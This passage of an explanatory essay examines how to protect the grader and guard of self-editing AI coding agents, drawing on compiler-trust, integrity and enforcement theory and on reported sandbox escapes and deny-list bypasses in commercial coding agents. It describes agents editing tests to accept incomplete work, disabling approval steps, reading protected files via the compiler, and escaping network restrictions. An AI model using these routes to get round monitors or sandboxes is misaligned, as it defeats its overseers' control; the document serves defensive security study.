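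Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who builds it with untrusted tools. He used a compiler to show this, but said that an assembler, a loader or processor microcode would have worked too. Programs in interpreted languages such as Python have the same problem, because something has to build the interpreter.

A self-editing agent with access to the build recipe could change what goes into the guard without an elaborate attack. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines how to hide part of a research program from a coding agent that has to compile it. It counts the build files among the trusted components because an agent that can edit a recipe, or choose the options passed to it, can make the build reveal a protected file.

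Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answers Thompson with a test that uses a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler's program file and *s* the source code that supposedly produced it. Let *T* be a different compiler, and write c(*s*, *X*) for the result of compiling *s* with *X*. The tester compiles the source twice:

*B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*)

*B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁)

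*B*₁ will usually contain different bytes from *A* because a different compiler produced it. But both should behave as *s* specifies, so they should produce the same output when they compile *s*. If *B*₂ matches *A* bit for bit, the source accurately represents the suspect program. Wheeler first checks that *A* can reproduce itself from *s*, because otherwise the tester could learn little from a mismatch.

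*T* can have other flaws as long as it has no alteration that affects this compilation. That is more plausible if *T* and *A* have different origins. The test does not show whether the source itself is good. If the agent put a fault in the guard's source, a perfect match would confirm that the running program has the fault too.

Wheeler doubts that a central trusted builder solves the problem, since the builder becomes the best place to attack. His test lets several independent parties check a compiler after its release. The same concern applies to a fixed core, because moving the build to a protected machine concentrates trust in that machine.

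Few teams will double-compile their compiler, but they can make their builds hermetic and reproducible. A hermetic build can read only the inputs its recipe declares, with no network access and no leftover files from earlier work. A reproducible build produces identical bytes from identical inputs, so a second machine can repeat it and compare the results.

Hermetic builds also help calculate the closure. Reading the code does not always reveal every dependency, because some can be selected at run time. In a hermetic build, undeclared inputs are absent, so a forgotten module usually causes an error instead of silently bringing in the agent's version. To get the same protection after the build, the developer has to run the core where it cannot load code or settings from the workspace.

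The tasks used for grading are also part of the core, so a developer who protects the grader but lets strangers supply its tasks leaves the core open to tampering. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that poisoned benchmarks could lead some self-editing agents to write insecure code on later, ordinary tasks of the same kind, and that the contamination often survived further rounds of self-editing on clean benchmarks.

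### How the core can change

A core that nobody could update would keep its faults, as Ganesan's verifiers show. The agent may also offer an improvement, such as a faster location helper that the guard could use. Accounting departments have long had a similar problem with their books, which staff must change regularly but not at will.

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) turns commercial practice into a model for protecting data against improper changes. Users can change protected data only through certified procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another and logs enough to reconstruct the operation. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Input from outside starts out untrusted, and a procedure must either convert it into valid data or reject it.

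The model also requires separation of duty, meaning that the person who certifies a procedure must not also carry it out. In an accounts office, for example, a clerk might prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but could not issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared himself.

Applied to the invented repository, the model treats the core's files as protected data and the agent's new helper as untrusted input. An update could then go through these stages:

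1. The agent submits the new helper as a proposal, which the running core treats as data and does not load.
2. The existing core tests the proposal, using tests that the agent did not write.
3. Someone other than the author of the change approves it.
4. A machine that the agent cannot reach builds the approved version from declared inputs and signs the result with a cryptographic key.
5. The program that starts the core verifies the signature, switches to the new version and keeps the old one.

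The signature shows that the authorised build process produced this exact version, not that the approval was wise. The agent also must not choose which signed version runs, because an older one may contain a fault that a later version fixed.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies similar rules to skills, the packaged instructions and code that an agent loads for particular tasks. A skill cannot change during a session. If a person approves a change, the result is a new skill that must be verified again before the next session. The log records fingerprints of the content before and after the change, as well as requests that the person refused.

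Changes to the grader need extra care because a new grader can make a worse agent look better. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes grading a fixed set of candidate agents with the old grader, the new one and a protected reference. The comparison shows which decisions would change and whether the changes agree with independent results. The paper also recommends recording which components each check relies on, so that the check runs again if any of them is edited. For the guard, the dependency closure would supply that record.

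Reviewing each update separately may miss a gradual loss of control. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* gives an example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look minor. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that integrity failures can accumulate because later generations inherit the edits that survive. A reviewer should therefore compare a proposed version with both an older trusted version and its immediate predecessor.

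Rollback is the remedy when a bad update gets through. SELF stores each verified build and uses a pointer to select the active one, so moving the pointer back undoes an update. Dong and colleagues caution that this restores the software but may not reverse lasting changes to data or external effects. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that rollback must withdraw a component's effects along with the component. If a faulty guard approved a write, restoring the old guard won't undo the write, and someone will need the core's log to find it.

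### What a fixed core costs

A fixed core limits self-improvement, sometimes by blocking the changes people most want. SELF refused all five hostile requests in its trial, but it also declined ten of the 23 genuine ones because they required changes to protected components. Eight of the ten needed the mail-synchronisation component. The requests that SELF could not carry out included the three most popular on Mailspring's forum and accounted for 65 per cent of the votes for the community requests in the trial.

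Dong and colleagues see some value in these refusals, since the owners can learn from repeated requests for the same protected component where they might widen the boundary. The users still have to wait for a developer. For requests within the boundary, SELF took a median of seven minutes to produce a working build. However, two of the twelve changes it activated worked only partly, even though they passed every test.

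A restriction can also cut off a line of research. One of the Lean agents tried to break theorems into smaller parts with tools that launched other programs, which the runtime forbids. A descendant that removed those tools solved only 13.2 per cent of its problems. Li, Wu and colleagues found that later agents had other difficulties with the same approach, so the ban was probably not the only obstacle.

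In the Infinity Machine, the core included the list of search strategies offered to each agent. Ganesan replaced the mathematics strategies by hand, and the first session afterwards produced one of the project's four new results on open problems in quantum information. Under Ganesan's rules, the system could not have made this change itself. The list did not grant permissions or set grades, so Ganesan could have left it out of the core and let the agent change it. Ganesan now plans to let the system propose strategies through the gate. A small core therefore gives the agent more freedom and leaves people with less code to verify.

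People also have to maintain the core and its build. When an outside library needs a security fix, they must update the lock file and release a new version. When someone repairs a shared module, they must decide whether the core's copy needs the repair too. They have to protect the signing key, and they have to review proposals promptly, because delays will tempt colleagues to set up the automatic nightly rebuild that restores the overlap.

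A developer working alone cannot divide these duties among several people, as a company can. Ganesan wrote the Infinity Machine's verifiers, repaired its core and checked its results, with Claude as a coding assistant. The agents whose work the core graded were also versions of Claude.

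## Can a path or a command's text show what an edit will do?

With a fixed core, the developer does not have to predict how an edit will affect the guard. In the other designs, the monitor has to make some of those predictions, and supporters of these designs disagree about how much a path or a command's text can reveal. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the write question (whether a program wrote to a protected file) from the behaviour question (whether protected code now acts differently).

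In the invented repository, the two have different answers. When the agent rewrites the location helper in `shared/`, it writes nothing to `guard/`, so a path rule correctly reports no violation. Let *g*(*r*) be the guard's decision on a request *r* before the edit, and *g*′(*r*) its decision afterwards. The guard's behaviour is unchanged only if

*g*′(*r*) = *g*(*r*) for every request *r*

A monitor can determine from a single event whether a command writes to the guard, but the edit's effect on the guard's behaviour depends on every request the guard could receive, and most of those have not arrived when the monitor has to decide.

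Defenders of path rules mostly need to know which files a command will write to. Sistla and colleagues doubt that a command's text can show even that. Results from the theory of computation show how far each doubt is justified.

### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and deciding it means giving the right answer in finite time for every program. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length or the modules it names.

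The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether the guard behaves as it did before an edit. Anyone could then use it on an arbitrary program *a* and input *i*:

1. Write a location helper that first runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then does exactly what the old helper did.
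2. Ask the checker whether the guard behaves the same with this helper.

If *a* stops, the guard gives its old answers after a delay. If *a* never stops, the guard never answers a request that needs the helper. The checker would therefore reveal whether *a* stops on *i*. Turing showed that no program can do this for every *a* and *i*, so the checker cannot exist.

For self-edits, this means that no tool can correctly report, for every possible change to `shared/`, whether the guard's decisions will change. The theorem doesn't rule out analysing a particular change. Rewording a comment normally has no effect on a program, and a programmer can often prove that a short rewrite preserves a function's results. If the old and new guards answer the same request differently, that proves the behaviour has changed.

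Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads an AI assistant's programs before they run. If the rule is that a program must never perform some operation, watching a program run can confirm a violation, but no system of checkable evidence can prove that every compliant program is safe. One of his example programs searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unresolved when he wrote. The program passed every test he ran, up to a million steps.

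In practice, computers have finite memory and a monitor can impose a time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a limit makes such rules decidable, but that a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also finds that simulation can decide whether a bounded agent is safe, but too slowly to be practical.

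Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the hard cases come from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The theorem therefore gives little reason not to check an agent's ordinary edits, but more reason not to rely on the check when hostile text may be steering the agent.

### Cohen's argument about viruses

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proves that no program can identify every virus by its appearance without also flagging programs that are not viruses. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". If the detector flags the program, it does not spread, and if the detector clears the program, it spreads, so the detector is wrong either way.

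Cohen extended the argument to two versions of one program, which is closer to comparing the old and new helper. Each version runs a supposed equivalence checker on the pair, and the two then act differently if the checker reports that they are equivalent, or alike if it reports a difference.

The construction resembles the one in *The Self-Improvement Problem* and is likewise a reason to keep the checker out of the agent's reach. But hiding the checker would not make it complete, because Rice's theorem applies even to programs that never consult the checker. Detection can still be useful, since Cohen points out that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, even though no scheme detects every virus.

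Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. A compiler that compiles its own next version fits this definition, and so does an agent that writes its successor. Detecting self-modification is therefore not enough, because a detector would also flag the work the developer assigned.

The 1987 paper adds that data and programs are not fundamentally different, because information has meaning only through how something interprets it. A rule that protects source code but not settings is therefore inadequate, because changing the settings can also change what the agent does.

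### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether a subject could ever obtain a right that it was not supposed to have. Their model has a table of subjects, objects and rights, like Anderson's, and a fixed set of commands that change the table. A command may test whether certain rights are present before it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

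They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system, by building a system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer:

- A chain of subjects, each owning the next, stands for the machine's tape.
- Each subject's rights over itself record the symbol in one cell of the tape. At the machine's current position, an extra right records its state.
- Each command carries out one kind of move, and creates a new subject when the machine reaches fresh tape.

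The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety would therefore solve the halting problem.

The result applies to a harness in which the agent can add permission rules, create tools with their own rights or start other agents. No general method can tell, for every such harness, whether some sequence of permitted steps would give the agent the right to write to `guard/`. Particular harnesses may still be easy to analyse. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because they only have to consider restricted or individual cases. If no permitted step can grant the right, the agent cannot gain it, which is a good reason to keep permission rules out of the workspace.

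Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also gave an algorithm for systems whose commands each perform a single operation, but considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the original paper, one of them in its proof about the difficulty of this case. Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the general question decidable, but the answer may still take impractically long to compute.

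Even a perfect answer would not show what an edit will do, because the model records who holds which rights but not what files contain. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it covers the agent's permission but not its authority.

### What a monitor can enforce during a run

A monitor that acts while a program runs doesn't have to predict anything. It can wait until the program is about to break the policy and stop it then. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed in 2000 that a mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

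- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing it does later can repair the violation.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad event never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad event is an unauthorised operation. A ban on information flow fails the first condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done with a different secret. A requirement that a resource eventually become available fails the third, because the program could always grant access later.

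In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider corrected this account in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. They showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets Schneider's conditions, but that some policies that meet them still can't be enforced by any monitor. They also compared monitoring with checking a program before it runs and with rewriting it before it runs. One of their example policies forbids writes to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold its start-up code. Another requires a program to behave like a given reference program.

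| Policy | Check before the run | Monitor during the run | Rewrite before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never write to the protected cells | Not for every program | Yes | Yes |
| Behave like the reference program | Not for every program | Not for every program | Yes |

The disk policy has the same form as the write question, which is why a kernel sandbox can protect `guard/` from direct writes but a check on a command's text can't.

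The guarantee depends on a tamper-proof monitor that is always invoked. Schneider warns that identifying the relevant events can take detailed knowledge of the system. For example, a rule against sending messages has to cover every way of sending one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

The reference-program policy corresponds to the behaviour question. A monitor that watches one run at a time cannot enforce this policy in general, but a rewriter can, without deciding whether a program complies. In Hamlen and colleagues' proof, the rewriter replaces every submitted program with the reference. They call the example uninteresting in practice, but a fixed core does nearly the same thing by giving the guard its approved helper regardless of what the agent wrote.

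A monitor can also enforce a stricter policy in place of the one it can't enforce. For example, "the guard never loads a file that the agent wrote" is a safety property because loading a file is a single event. Type enforcement can express this policy.

Some policies for agents also depend on judgements that no program makes reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of a rule about text that contains personal information. A monitor can apply the rule consistently, but it relies on a judge to classify the text. Because the judge can be wrong, the monitor guarantees only that the rule is followed according to the judge's verdicts.

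### Refusing when unsure

Supporters of strict monitors have a good reply to these theorems, which is that a monitor need not decide exactly. It may refuse whenever it is unsure. Let *H* be the set of edits that leave the guard's decisions unchanged and *A* the set that the monitor accepts. The guard is protected if

*A* ⊆ *H*

Rice's theorem rules out a program that accepts exactly the edits in *H*, but not one that accepts only some of them, which computer scientists call a conservative approximation. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of checking that a program will eventually stop. A check that accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps wrongly refuses one that needs 101. In the extreme case, as Schneider notes, the stricter policy allows no runs at all.

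Pérez-Acle adds a requirement in the other direction. If *O* is the set of edits that the monitor has to accept because the developer needs them, then a useful monitor satisfies

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *H*

The practical task is to find a checkable set *A* that fits between the other two. This is impossible if *O* contains every harmless edit, but developers rarely need all of them. Pérez-Acle also proves that any sound set of rules *n* bits long leaves out some acceptable program of about *n* bits. Longer rules can admit more acceptable programs, but no finite, sound set of rules admits them all.

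The invented repository offers several choices for *A*:

- The monitor could refuse every write to the guard's dependency closure. This is safe if the closure is complete, but it stops the agent from editing eight files that it needs for ordinary work.
- The monitor could accept edits to those files only if they alter comments or layout. The agent could then tidy the location helper but not make it faster.
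- The monitor could accept a faster helper that comes with a proof that it returns the same locations as the old one. Schneider describes a related technique, proof-carrying code, in which a machine checks the accompanying proof before the program runs. Someone has to produce the proof, and the proof checker joins the trusted computing base.

A test suite is a different kind of approximation, because it errs towards acceptance whenever it misses a case.

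A monitor that refuses when unsure can still let most benign runs through. Tether, which applies worst-case assumptions to data flows it can't observe, stopped 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of benign runs on its two benchmarks. That result is for system-level policies and doesn't cover the harder question of whether an edited module still behaves as before. Cohen warned in 1987 that imprecise policies generally make a system less usable over time, for example as integrity labels drift towards untrusted.

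A list of forbidden commands is not conservative in this sense, because it accepts whatever its author left out.

### Fifteen routes to one file

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, a case study by Shobhan Roy of the University of Iowa, shows how this works in daily use. Roy runs Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read them to build the program, but the agent must not, because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

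Four mechanisms are meant to limit the agent's access to those files. A container, an isolated environment for running programs, determines which user account the agent uses and which folders it can access. The harness adds permission rules and a sandbox. The fourth mechanism, an instruction file, states the rule in plain language but does not enforce it. Because the compiler and the agent use the same account in the same container, none of the three enforcing mechanisms can distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's.

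Roy classified fifteen kinds of route by which the protected contents could reach the agent:

| Refused by | Routes | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | An ordinary command names the file openly |
| Sandbox only | 7 | The command's text does not match the listed program or path |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The harness's own file-reading tool, which the sandbox leaves out |
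| Neither | 5 | A permitted program reads the file on the agent's behalf |

The container blocked none of them, because the protected files sit inside the project folder that the agent needs. The five routes that neither mechanism covers run through the build recipe, the compiler's other output modes, the version-control history, hooks, and an outside tool server. Roy considers the compiler route the most important. The compiler must be allowed to read the file for the build to work, and the agent can run the compiler.

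The study is better evidence about what the rules can express than about how often they fail. Roy's table has 60 cells, one for each combination of route and mechanism. Four come directly from the rules, five from Anthropic's documentation, and 21 from Roy's reasoning. The remaining 30 follow from the set-up, since the container covers none of the routes and the instruction file isn't enforced. Roy tested only two of the fifteen routes, using decoy files, and the harness refused both. No one else checked the classification. It assumes an ordinary user who can't change the harness or install a kernel policy, so an administrator could do better.

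### The growth of a deny list

Roy also recorded what happened to one deny list over five weeks, during which it protected the same two locations throughout.

| Revision | Rules afterwards | New command names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | – |
| First | 488 | 118 |
| Second | 540 | 13 |
| Third | 556 | 4 |
| Fourth | 586 | 0 |

The fourth revision added no names to the list because it fixed a different gap. Fifteen commands already on the list were blocked for the protected folder but not for the single protected file. The falling number of new names is therefore not evidence that the list was nearly complete. Each rule covers one command and one target, so the rule language cannot require the same protection for the folder and the file. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory, which closes that gap but not the routes that command matching misses.

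Other people's lists have similar weaknesses. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports an automated study of 1,709 command deny lists from GitHub, which found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

The list also blocked legitimate work. In seven weeks of research, the harness refused 64 commands, 54 of which chained several commands together. Only one part of each chain matched a rule, but the harness refused the whole chain. A typical chain would have deleted the old build folder and then compiled the code, but the rule against deletion blocked both steps.

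Only four of the refusals concerned a protected file, though Roy treats this as a lower bound because of how he sorted the cases. Most came from rules that confined the agent to certain locations or blocked destructive commands. None stopped ordinary work on the protected files. The sample leaves out refusals by the built-in file tools, and the counts cannot be used to calculate an error rate. But they do show that text matching can be too lax and too strict at once, because it judges a line of text rather than an access to a file.

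### Conditions for a rule that could work

Roy sets out what a check would need in order to let the compiler read a file while keeping its contents from the agent:

1. It runs when a program opens the file and knows which program will use the contents. A check at the start of a command comes too early, because a command names a program and only the opening names a file.
2. Permission does not pass to programs that the reader starts. Otherwise one of them could become a confused deputy.
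3. The process that starts the reader cannot satisfy the check on its behalf. Otherwise the agent could get round the rule by starting the compiler.
4. It limits what the reader may hand back, because the agent can see the compiler's output.

Roy found no existing system that meets the third condition. The closest is ActPlane, a 2026 research system that works at the operating-system level and tracks the agent's process and all its descendants. The compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, so the build fails. If the policy makes an exception for the compiler, the agent can use that exception too.

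An ordinary user can approximate the rule with a broker, a separate account that holds the protected files and builds the program. The agent tells the broker which version of its code to build and receives a filtered reply. A reply limited to whether the build succeeded omits the error messages the agent needs to correct its work, but those messages may quote protected lines. Roy therefore recommends a broker only when the protected files are stable and separate from the code under development.

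The study doesn't directly cover writes, so the following points are inferences. Direct writes are probably easier to stop than reads, because a build has to read the protected files but seldom has to change them. A sandbox could refuse writes to `guard/` without making an exception for the compiler. That should close the routes through the compiler, the build recipe and the version-control tool, but hooks and outside tool servers would remain open if they run outside the sandbox.

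Indirect changes look harder. When the agent saves a new location helper in `shared/`, none of the mechanisms Roy examined could let the agent's own tools use it while blocking the guard from using it. By analogy with his first three conditions, the check would have to run when the guard loads the helper, and hold even if the agent starts the guard itself. The fourth condition would require a limit on what the helper may return to the guard. A simple limit could accept only locations inside the workspace, but it would still accept wrong ones there.

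## Who later runs what the agent wrote?

A sandbox limits a process while it runs, but the files the process writes stay in the workspace afterwards. The developer's editor, version-control helper and build tools may then read or run those files. Most of these tools run outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights, so sandboxing the agent's process is enough only if none of them relies on what the agent wrote.

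### Biba's integrity model

Researchers working for the US Air Force studied a similar problem in the 1970s. Earlier work on military computers had mostly concerned secrecy. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Biba asked how to keep people from improperly changing information that others depend on. He assumed that someone had already checked that a program behaved correctly, and looked for rules to keep it correct.

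Biba separated direct threats, in which an attacker writes to a protected object, from indirect ones, in which a trusted program uses data or code that an attacker has supplied. He compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poison hidden in food. To stop a direct threat, a monitor only has to check which program is writing and which object it writes to. To stop an indirect threat, it also has to track where the information came from and how it got there.

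In Biba's model, every program and file has an integrity level. Let I(*x*) be the level of *x*. Under what Biba called the strict integrity policy, a program *p* may read a file *f* only if

I(*p*) ≤ I(*f*)

and may write to *f* only if

I(*f*) ≤ I(*p*)

Running a file counts as reading it, because a program gets its instructions from the file. Another rule stops a program from calling one with a higher level than its own.

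Biba proved that under these rules information cannot move from a less trusted file to a more trusted one, however many programs pass it along. Each program's level is no higher than that of the file it reads and no lower than that of the file it writes, so the levels can only stay the same or fall from one file to the next.

One of his examples was a library routine that plans routes for military logistics. Anybody may use the routine, but if a critical program calls it, the routine needs at least as much protection as that program. Likewise, the location helper in `shared/` needs at least as much protection as the guard, because the guard depends on it.

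### Why host tools break the rule

Let *a* be a sandboxed agent, *h* a host tool and *f* a file in the workspace. If the agent may write *f* and the host tool may read it, Biba's two rules together require

I(*h*) ≤ I(*f*) ≤ I(*a*)

The host tool can therefore be no more trusted than the agent. But developers sandbox the agent because they trust it less than their editor, so an ordinary shared workspace breaks the rule even when it is configured correctly. Host tools need to read project files, since an editor has to open the source code and a version-control helper has to scan the repository for changes.

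Biba also described less strict policies, which would treat the same event differently:

| Policy | What happens when an editor extension reads a file the agent wrote | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The monitor refuses | The extension cannot use much of the project |
| Low-water mark | The monitor allows it and lowers the extension to the file's level | The extension cannot write to more trusted files until it restarts |
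| Ring | The monitor allows it and the extension keeps its level | The extension has to check what it reads |
| Audit only | The monitor allows it and records the lower level | The record does not prevent any harm |

The sandboxes in current products most closely resemble the ring policy, which stops a program from writing to more trusted files but lets trusted programs read anything. Biba noted that this policy makes each reader responsible for checking its own inputs, and that someone has to verify that it does. Most host tools predate coding agents, so their makers could assume that a person had written or reviewed a project's settings.

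### Four classes of escape

Pillar, a security company, found evidence that this matters in practice when it examined Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity (Google's coding environment for agents). *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Eilon Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises seven findings that Pillar reproduced. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted component outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

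Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four classes, one of which is incomplete deny lists. Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only the operations on a list, and some operating-system features missing from that list could run code outside the sandbox. Permitting operations by default violates the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Four of the seven findings involve configuration that acts as code. In each, the agent wrote project files it was allowed to write, and software outside the sandbox later ran code because of them. The monitor checked the write but not the later execution, so mediation was incomplete, and the outside software broke Biba's rule about reading.

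Codex treated a command as read-only because of its name and ran it without asking for approval, although the command's arguments could give it other effects. Complete mediation requires checking each access, and a command's name does not determine which accesses it will make.

The remaining class involves privileged local services. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach a local service of Docker, a system for running programs in containers. The service had wider rights than the agents and could become a confused deputy, misusing those rights on their behalf. This arrangement violates both least privilege and Biba's rule against calling on a more trusted program.

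The classes overlap. One of the Cursor findings in the configuration class also involved a path rule that failed to recognise version-control data stored under an unusual name. The configuration findings are the clearest evidence about host tools. The deny-list and command-name findings show weaknesses in the boundary itself, which a better sandbox or approval rule could fix without changing the tools outside it.

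### Fixes and the dispute over severity

According to Pillar, the vendors fixed five of the seven findings:

| Product | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (three findings) | Configuration that acts as code | Fixed, two of them in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Command trusted by name | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Privileged local service | Fixed |
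| Antigravity | Incomplete deny list | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | Configuration that acts as code | Google lowered the severity |

Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but considered them difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or rely on the user to trust a repository containing hostile instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either one. It also reports Pillar's reply that developers who use these agents risk trusting a poisoned repository every day.

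Pillar and Google disagree about how often this will happen, and neither gives a figure. Pillar's position is plausible, since a researcher at Anthropic got an employee to run a harmful prompt by mixing it with routine set-up work. Google's argument also covers only attacks. A self-editing agent may change build or editor settings as part of its assigned work, and a mistake in those settings could affect a host tool even without any hostile text.

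Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software that records what an agent wrote and which program outside the sandbox used it, the kind of monitoring the series recommends. The vendors' fixes are good evidence for the individual findings, but seven findings cannot establish Pillar's prediction that thousands more will follow.

A sandbox that confines writes to the workspace limits the agent to effects that pass through some reader of the workspace. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it reduces the agent's authority, although the agent still has more authority than permission. So Cohen and colleagues go too far when they also argue that an agent was never really sandboxed if it can write the future inputs of other systems.

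### When the harness reads the agent's files

A harness can be the trusted program that relies on the agent's output. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's file tools and hooks run outside its sandbox. Several flaws disclosed in 2026 arose where these parts interact with sandboxed commands.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a vulnerability from February. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux protected one settings file but left another unprotected if it did not exist when the sandbox started. Hostile code in the sandbox could create the missing file, and Claude Code would act on it with the user's rights the next time it started. The sandbox otherwise confined the running process correctly, but that process could still influence a later, unconfined one.

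GitLab's April advisory, *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), describes a flaw in Claude Code that let two components together write outside the workspace, though neither could do so alone. A sandboxed command redirected a path, and Claude Code's unsandboxed process then followed it. *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions before 2.1.64 as affected.

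This flaw shows why a designer cannot test the two sides of a boundary separately. Let Write(*c*) be everything that a sandboxed command can change alone, and Write(*t*) everything that the unsandboxed process can change alone. When they share a workspace, the set of things they can change together may be larger than

Write(*c*) ∪ Write(*t*)

In a November post on DEV Community, rulestack (2026) reported another flaw of this type in Claude Code on macOS before version 2.1.251. It involved the interaction between sandboxed commands and the unsandboxed editing tool.

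Harness makers also let a repository's own settings run code before the user had agreed to trust the repository, a mistake that the makers of the VS Code editor had fixed in 2021. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) traces the problem from a 2022 disclosure by Justin Steven to reports by the security companies Sonar and Manifold Security in April and September 2026. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) counts eight such flaws in seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched at publication.

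The way vendors fixed the problem affected whether it came back. VS Code doesn't run version-control operations until the user trusts the workspace, so a single check covers every feature. According to paddo, Claude Code instead removed dangerous settings at each point where it called the version-control program. A feature added later did not remove all of them, and one route was still open in September. Complete mediation is easier to maintain when new code has to pass an existing check than when its author has to remember to add one.

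Ordinary cloning does not copy the settings that these flaws depend on, so an attacker has to deliver the folder another way, such as in an archive. A self-editing agent already has the folder, so the sandbox's protected paths have to keep it from changing those settings.

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several US universities and two security groups, looks beyond coding agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component and argues that the surrounding system has to enforce the security policy. Like the survey by Christodorescu and colleagues, it examines eleven attacks on real products. Its summary records which of five principles each attack violated:

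| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Protection against human error | 2 |

The counts depend partly on how the researchers interpret each principle. Their descriptions of the individual cases add one violation each to the counts for least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance. They chose the cases as representative examples, so the table does not show how common each failure is. Most of the attacks stole data, which helps explain why every attack violated the information flow principle.

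The two tamper-resistance cases most resemble the problem of host tools. In one, text from an untrusted document or website entered ChatGPT's memory, and the application relied on it in later conversations. In the other, hostile instructions led Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, to change its own settings file, which let it run unauthorised code on the developer's machine. In both cases, the agent wrote to a store that a trusted part of the system later read.

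For Amp, the paper recommends that the agent should be unable to modify security-critical settings and that a person should approve any changes to them. This would protect the list of protected folders in the invented repository, but it would protect the location helper only if the developer recognised that ordinary source code was also security-critical.

Some critics doubt that any system-level defence can hold a sufficiently capable agent. The paper considers an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running internally with some safeguards disabled, used a shared package service to bypass network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. It attributes the failure to incomplete mediation, excessive privilege and uncontrolled information flow, and concludes that designers have to apply complete mediation, least privilege and information flow control to shared services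 and indirect routes too. That diagnosis is fair, but it leaves open how many such routes a designer can find in a large, general-purpose service. The paper acknowledges that this kind of containment is difficult to build and validate.

### Reviewing files before the host uses them

Biba's inequality, I(*h*) ≤ I(*f*) ≤ I(*a*), fails when the host tool *h* is more trusted than the agent *a*. A developer can have someone review the file *f* and raise its integrity level, lower the tool to the agent's level, or allow the access and log it.

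Docker's *Workspace trust*, part of the documentation for its agent sandboxes, advises developers to treat files that an agent has changed like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. It recommends reviewing the files before committing, building or opening the project in an editor, because any of these actions can run code. Docker singles out build files, editor settings, version-control hooks and the configuration of automated testing services.

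This advice is useful because it focuses on the moment when a file crosses the boundary. It also fits the Clark and Wilson model, in which outside input stays untrusted until an approved procedure accepts it. But Docker's default set-up does not enforce the wait, because the agent works directly on the host's copy of the project and its changes appear there immediately.

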